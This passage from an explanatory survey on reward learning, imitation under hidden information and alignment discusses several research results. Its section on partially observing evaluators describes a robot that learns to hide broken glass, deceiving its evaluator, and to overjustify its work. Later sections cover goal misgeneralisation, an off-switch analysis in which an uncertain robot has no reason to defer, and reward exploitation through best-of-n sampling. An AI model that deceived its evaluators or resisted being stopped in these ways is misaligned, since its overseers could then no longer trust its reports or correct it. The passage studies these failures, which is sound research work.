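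Ruan and colleagues ran four simulations, including one with real highway data and one with images of digits. Their method performed best in all four, and in the first it consistently outperformed the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same advantage over the expert in a simulation where the backdoor condition holds. But these methods were given a correct causal diagram and, in several cases, useful knowledge about the reward. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper, *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, that the causal structure such methods require is not always available. A diagram also cannot replace missing information. In the example of going or waiting, a policy that ignores the condition averages at most 0, so it cannot match the expert's 0.5.

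### When the hidden condition lasts

A learner can sometimes discover the condition by acting. Suppose the condition stays the same for 100 decisions and going once reveals it. A learner that goes once, and continues only if the condition is good, earns an average total of 48.5, compared with 50 for the expert.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of problem, in which a hidden context stays fixed for an episode. It compares learners that train only on recordings with learners that also practice in the environment. In the simplest test, one of five levers is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the learner gets a signal, sometimes wrong, of whether the lever was correct.

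A learner trained only on recordings can get stuck on its first guess. It has seen that the expert's past pulls are good evidence about the correct lever, and it treats its own past pulls in the same way. After a history of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, it considers context $c$ probable in proportion to

$$p(c)\prod_i P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c)\ \times\ \prod_i \pi^E(a_i\mid s_i,c),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. The second product should be there only if the expert chose the actions. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and the signal is wrong 20% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and the signal is negative. Without the second product, the probability that this lever is correct falls from 20% to 6%. With it, the probability rises to 86%, so the learner will probably pull the same lever again, which strengthens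 its conviction further. For the learner to correct itself reliably, the signal would have to be wrong less than about 1% of the time.

Swamy and colleagues ran each setting for 2,000 steps and 100 trials. The learner that practiced matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. The learner trained on recordings succeeded in some settings, but a slight change in the error rates could make it pick a lever at random and keep repeating it, which is correct in one episode out of five.

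They also prove bounds on how far the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's in the long run. For learners that practice, the bound depends only on the errors they still make late in the episode. For learners trained on recordings, it depends on the sum of all their errors, and in some problems the shortfall is as large as the bound allows. The bound for learners that practice covers inverse reinforcement learning methods that try out policies in the environment. It requires that the history eventually reveal what the learner needs to know about the context and, for some methods, that early mistakes can be repaired.

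In two simulated robot tasks, the expert knew the target speed and the learner did not. Giving the learner a history of the last five time steps lowered its performance when it trained only on recordings. A learner that practiced and could ask what the expert would have done showed no sharp decline, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden variables that change during an episode and to confounders that even the expert cannot see.

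### Rewards and beliefs

An agent may also differ from the learner in what it believes. A noisy agent that cannot see the condition has to guess it. If it thinks the condition is good with probability $q$, it values going at $q\,r_{\text{good}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{bad}}$. With $\beta=1$, $q=0.5$ and payoffs of 1 and −3, this value is −1, and the agent goes 27% of the time. An agent with $q=0.2$ and payoffs of 1 and −1.5 also values going at −1, so it behaves identically, even though it loses less in the bad condition and thinks that condition is more likely. The learner can infer only the combined value from their choices, so it cannot identify either the reward or the belief without knowing something about the other.

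Rawat and Rust make the general point by counting unknowns. In the two rooms, the choice frequencies don't determine the rewards even when the agent's beliefs are known, and unknown beliefs add four transition probabilities. Economists usually assume that people have correct beliefs (rational expectations), which lets researchers estimate these probabilities separately. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Suppose the condition is good half the time, but the agent believes $q=0.2$. A researcher who assumes rational expectations and knows that the good payoff is 1 will infer a bad payoff of −3 instead of the true −1.5.

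If the reward is known, a learner can instead use behavior to infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The choice of where to serve then reveals the server's beliefs about how each direction affects the chance of winning.

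Suppose a server is one point from winning the game, and expects to win it 70% of the time after losing this point. Serving in a direction that wins the point with probability $p$ is then worth $p+0.7(1-p)=0.7+0.3p$. If the server's choices show that serving wide is worth 0.03 more than serving at the body, the server must believe that serving wide wins the point 10 percentage points more often. The 70% is itself a belief, which is one reason the study also has to restrict the form beliefs can take.

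### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When people judge a system's behavior, the system may have information they lack. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, watching on video, approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. In later work they cite, language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

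Suppose a robot washes a glass. Putting it away intact is worth 2, breaking it and leaving the shards on the counter is worth 0, and breaking it and hiding the shards is worth −1. Opening the cupboard to show the evaluator the glass subtracts 0.2. If the evaluator sees a clean counter and a closed cupboard, they think there is a 90% chance the glass is intact and a 10% chance the robot has hidden the shards.

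| What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator believes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean counter, closed cupboard | 90% intact, 10% hidden shards | 1.7 |
| Clean counter, glass in open cupboard | Intact, cost of opening | 1.8 |
| Shards on counter, closed cupboard | Broken | 0 |
| Shards on counter, open cupboard | Broken, cost of opening | −0.2 |

A robot trained to maximize these scores will hide the shards whenever it breaks a glass, because that raises its score from 0 to 1.7. When the glass is intact, the robot will open the cupboard, which raises its score by 0.1 but lowers the real value by 0.2. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes both kinds of failure, which it calls deception and overjustification. It shows that if events fully determine what the evaluator sees, the optimal policies under standard RLHF maximize the return as it appears to the evaluator.

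A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can do better, but some ambiguity may remain. *When Your AIs Deceive You* treats a belief as a probability distribution $B(\xi\mid o)$ over the courses of events $\xi$ that might lie behind an observation $o$. Two return functions $G$ and $G'$ then produce the same scores exactly when

$$\sum_{\xi}B(\xi\mid o)\,\big[G'(\xi)-G(\xi)\big]=0\quad\text{for every observation } o.$$

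If the cupboard always stays closed, the learner can infer from the scores only that broken glass on the counter is worth 0 and that $0.9\,G(\text{intact})+0.1\,G(\text{hidden})=1.7$. The true values of 2 and −1 satisfy this equation, but so do 1 and 8, which would make it best to break every glass and hide the shards.

People are unlikely to assign probabilities to whole courses of events $\xi$, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as an intact glass or hidden shards. Let $R$ list the value of each feature, $\lambda(\xi)$ how strongly each is present in $\xi$, and $\epsilon(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes each to be present after seeing $o$. The true return is $\lambda(\xi)^{\top}R$, and the evaluator's score is $\epsilon(o)^{\top}R$. The ambiguity disappears if every $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the beliefs $\epsilon(o)$, because the same weighted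 sum of scores gives the return.

The four observations in the table meet this condition. The last two rows show that opening the cupboard is worth −0.2, so an intact glass must be worth 2. The first row then gives $0.9\times 2+0.1\,G(\text{hidden})=1.7$, so the learner can infer that hiding the shards is worth −1, even though the evaluator never knowingly saw this happen.

This calculation depends heavily on the belief model. If the learner assumed that the evaluator's beliefs were 80% and 20%, it would infer that hiding the shards is worth 0.5, and the robot would still hide them. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a model from the internal representations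 of a large pretrained AI model, provided that a linear map from these to the evaluator's features agrees with the evaluator's beliefs. The proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it experimentally.

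## Is partial identifiability a serious obstacle for alignment?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. A reward function learned from people's choices or judgments is usually partly arbitrary, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### The case for a theory of reward learning

Joar Skalse, who led the work on invariance partitions and STARC, thinks partial identifiability matters a great deal. In 2025, he proposed a research agenda to establish which reward learning methods are reliable, and under what assumptions. He argues that a chess program that learns only from human games may become slightly better than the players it learns from by combining their best play, but it needs an objective to optimize to find entirely new strategies. He expects the same in other fields. If we want AI systems to do things that nobody can demonstrate, we will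 have to give them a reward function or something like it, and we will need to know whether we can trust the method that produced it. He doubts that testing alone can give enough assurance for very powerful systems, and wants guarantees based on explicit assumptions.

Skalse believes this research could come close to solving outer alignment, the part of alignment concerned with specifying the right objective. The theory should show how reward learning can solve it in practice, or why it can't. He estimated that something like a mathematical theory of outer alignment might take one to three years if more people worked on it.

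One critic doubted that the agenda tackles outer alignment itself and thought it more likely to clarify which reward functions people can realistically specify. Skalse concedes that inner alignment, which the theory doesn't address, may be the bigger problem. Inner alignment concerns whether a trained system adopts the objective its developers trained it on.

Basic questions about rewards also remain open, such as when two reward functions rank all policies the same way under every transition law. Shaping and scaling preserve the ranking, but so do some other changes. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if pressing a button leads to room A, 0.1 if it leads to room B, and 0 for anything else. Swapping the 1 and the 0.1 never changes the ranking of policies, because either way the agent does better by pressing the button more often and earlier.

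### Why much of the ambiguity may be harmless

Someone who only wants a good policy can often ignore the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues compared data sources and applications in a fixed environment, and found that the behavior of an optimal agent reveals less about the reward than almost any other source. The ambiguity left by almost any source therefore doesn't affect which behavior is optimal. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, which don't reveal how much better one outcome is than another. If a company learns a reward from plentiful noisy choices in one warehouse and uses it to run a robot in the same warehouse, the remaining ambiguity should cause the company little trouble.

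A general-purpose assistant has no such fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a system can reach very different states after deployment, its learned reward in those states will depend mostly on the learner's built-in tendencies. The transfer results showed that much smaller changes can also be enough to cause problems.

The effect of strong optimization depends on how the learned reward differs from the true one. If the two have exactly the same optimal policies, full optimization is safe and stopping early is the greater risk, as in the lopsided reward example. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, because practical algorithms may not find an optimal policy.

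With finite data, strong optimization can cause the failure, because a reward with a low average error can still be badly wrong about rare cases. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's responses is worthless in a way the training data never covered, and the reward model scores these responses above all others. A chatbot that samples one response will give a worthless one 0.01% of the time. If it samples 1,000 responses and returns the one with the highest score, the chance rises to about 10%, and with 100,000 samples a worthless response is almost certain. The reassuring result therefore applies best to systems with a narrow task that the training data covers thoroughly.

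### Machines that stay uncertain

Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, because an objection is evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

Suppose a robot has watched a person in the original two rooms and must now act for them in the fully rewired building, starting in room 0. As in the earlier Bayesian example, it gives the room reward odds of 7 to 2 over 0.9 times the move reward. Each reward has a plan that returns 9 if that reward is the true one and 0 if the other is. If the robot acts on its best guess, it expects a return of 7. If it first asks which room the person wants to be in, and gets a reliable answer, it expects 9. It should ask if doing so reduces the return by less than 2. Watching the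 person for longer in the original building would not help, because the odds would remain 7 to 2.

Deference helps here because the person provides a different kind of evidence. It can help even when the robot learns nothing, because if the person can stop the robot and choose the room themselves, the outcome will reflect their preferences. This only works if the person understands the choice and has time to make it.

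But uncertainty alone gives the robot no reason to defer. Suppose the person can only answer "do what I have always done", which fits both rewards equally well. The odds stay at 7 to 2, so asking would yield 7 minus the reward lost by asking, and a robot that maximizes expected reward won't ask. If it also believes that the person would be equally likely to object under either reward, it has no reason to stop when they do. Designers who want it to stop anyway must add that requirement separately.

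Deference also depends on how well the robot interprets people. An evaluator who sees a clean counter will approve of the robot that hid the broken glass. A person may say they prefer dark chocolate and then choose milk chocolate, and a robot with the wrong model of either the statement or the choice may draw the wrong conclusion from both.

### Mistakes and values

Other researchers think that the main difficulty is separating human errors from human values. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has imagined a record of what a person would do in every possible situation. Even then, we would not know how to work out what the person wants, because some of the behavior is mistaken. Someone who keeps smoking may value smoking or may be failing to quit. The impossibility results of Armstrong and Mindermann concern the same problem.

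Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a second building separates the room reward from the move reward only if the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. We can also learn about this from evidence other than behavior, such as people's reports of which choices they regret and psychologists' studies of common errors, but the resulting models will still contain errors. Freedman and colleagues (2020), cited by Skalse and Abate, found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases. For example, a learner may infer that a shopper who bought rice prefers it to beans, when the shop had run out of beans.

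For learning human preferences, a wrong model of the agent seems a more serious problem than partial identifiability. An observer with the right model can calculate which parts of the reward are undetermined and plan around them, whereas one with the wrong model may not know that anything is missing.

### Reading a trained system's goals

Identifiability also matters when developers have chosen the reward themselves and want to know what goal the trained system pursues. Good behavior in training is consistent with many goals, including some that would lead to bad behavior in other situations.

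Experiments in 2022 showed this failure, which is known as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had required the same behavior in training, so the reward did not distinguish between them. In the same year, Shah and colleagues described an agent that had learned a route by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong route, the agent followed the new partner.

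Those experiments were easy to interpret because the agents' surroundings were simple. In general, observers must also infer what an agent believes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that if observers know a capable agent's goal and can see its choices in many altered environments, they can work out its model of the world. For example, an agent indifferent between trying a door and taking a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of the same prize must believe the door has a 30% chance of opening. But behavior alone can't reveal the goal and the model together, as with the agent that had to guess a hidden condition.

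Even if an observer knows an AI system's goal, seeing the system in only one environment may not be enough to predict its behavior in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a system that chooses between two treatments to maximize the share of patients with a good outcome. In the training environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure, and the system knows exactly how each treatment turns out. The observer wants to predict what the system will choose for patients who also take a drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen.

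| Situation | Expected good outcomes, treatment 0 | Expected good outcomes, treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone takes the drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone takes the drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

The models disagree because the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond to treatment once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. If the system knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if two shares add up to more than 1:

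- the share of all patients who had healthy blood pressure and did well on treatment 1;
- the share of all patients who had healthy blood pressure and did badly on treatment 0.

Here the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, so the observer can't rule it out. The sum could exceed 1 if most patients already had healthy blood pressure, so the system is more predictable when the new situation resembles what was common in training.

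### Inferring rewards from language models

Researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Suppose a developer starts with a baseline model $\pi_B$ and trains it with a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$. If training finds the best policy $\pi_E$, the formula that DPO uses relates the reward to the two models.

Now take one response from each model to the same prompt and shuffle them. The probability that $y_1$ came from the trained model and $y_2$ from the baseline is

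$$\frac{\pi_E(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_B(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_E(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_B(y_2\mid x)+\pi_E(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_B(y_1\mid x)}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\lambda}\right).$$

A classifier that learns to recognize the trained model's responses therefore learns differences in reward. *IR³* (2026) uses this idea with one response from the trained model and several from the baseline, and acknowledges the identifiability problem.

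Like preference comparisons, such methods can't recover the constant added to the reward for each prompt, or the scale of the reward if $\lambda$ is unknown. They also describe only what training changed, not any goals the baseline already had. As with noisy policies in general, some reward fits the difference between the models perfectly even if the second model learned only by copying text, so a good fit is no evidence that the model pursues a goal.

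In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on two small language models that they had trained to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They looked for a reward that scored the trained model's harmless outputs above the toxic outputs of the model before that training. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. When they retrained the smaller model with its recovered reward, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original reward.

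Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but assigned very different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers call this ambiguity a strength because it offers a range of rewards that reflect different human preferences. That interpretation is hard to accept, because a single classifier supplied the training reward. The differences came from the fitting procedure, so they aren't evidence of how people differ.

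In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measure the ambiguity and try to reduce it. They estimate a probability distribution over rewards, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model. They divide the data into five rounds and use each round's result as the prior for the next. In their main test, they retrained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

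This is an example of a poorly determined reward causing bad behavior. But the first round used only a fifth of the data, so the example shows the danger of too little data and leaves open what happens when ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the distribution over the weights, which shrank in every round. This measure can be misleading, because the volume shrinks even if the data determine only some of the weights. Their approximation also treats the weights as independent. Suppose that whenever one response in the data is longer than another, it is also more polite by the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of the weights on length and politeness. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, its correct standard deviation levels off at 0.71 however much data is collected, because one weight can rise as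 the other falls. Under the approximation, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, so an auditor would become confident in both weights without any evidence about whether the model favors length or politeness.

The uncertainty estimates were still useful for finding unusual inputs. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and compared the resulting outputs with normal ones. When one output of each kind was paired, the variance of the inferred reward was higher for the affected output about 87% of the time, while a toxicity classifier distinguished the two little better than chance.

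Another approach uses the cases that inference handles badly. *Learning from Failures* (2025) identifies failures among the preference pairs and includes them in the learning objective. It claims that this provably improves identifiability. Such examples can rule out a reward only if its predictions about them differ from the observed preferences. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists as an open question how identifiability degrades when inputs change or when someone chooses them adversarially.

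An auditor could look for prompts on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree, much as a second building separates the room reward from the move reward. Checking whether the inferred reward is correct is harder. Joselowitz et al. and Bou et al. could do this because they had chosen the training reward themselves. The largest model in either study had 8 billion parameters. An auditor who examines a model because its goals are unknown has no true reward to compare with.
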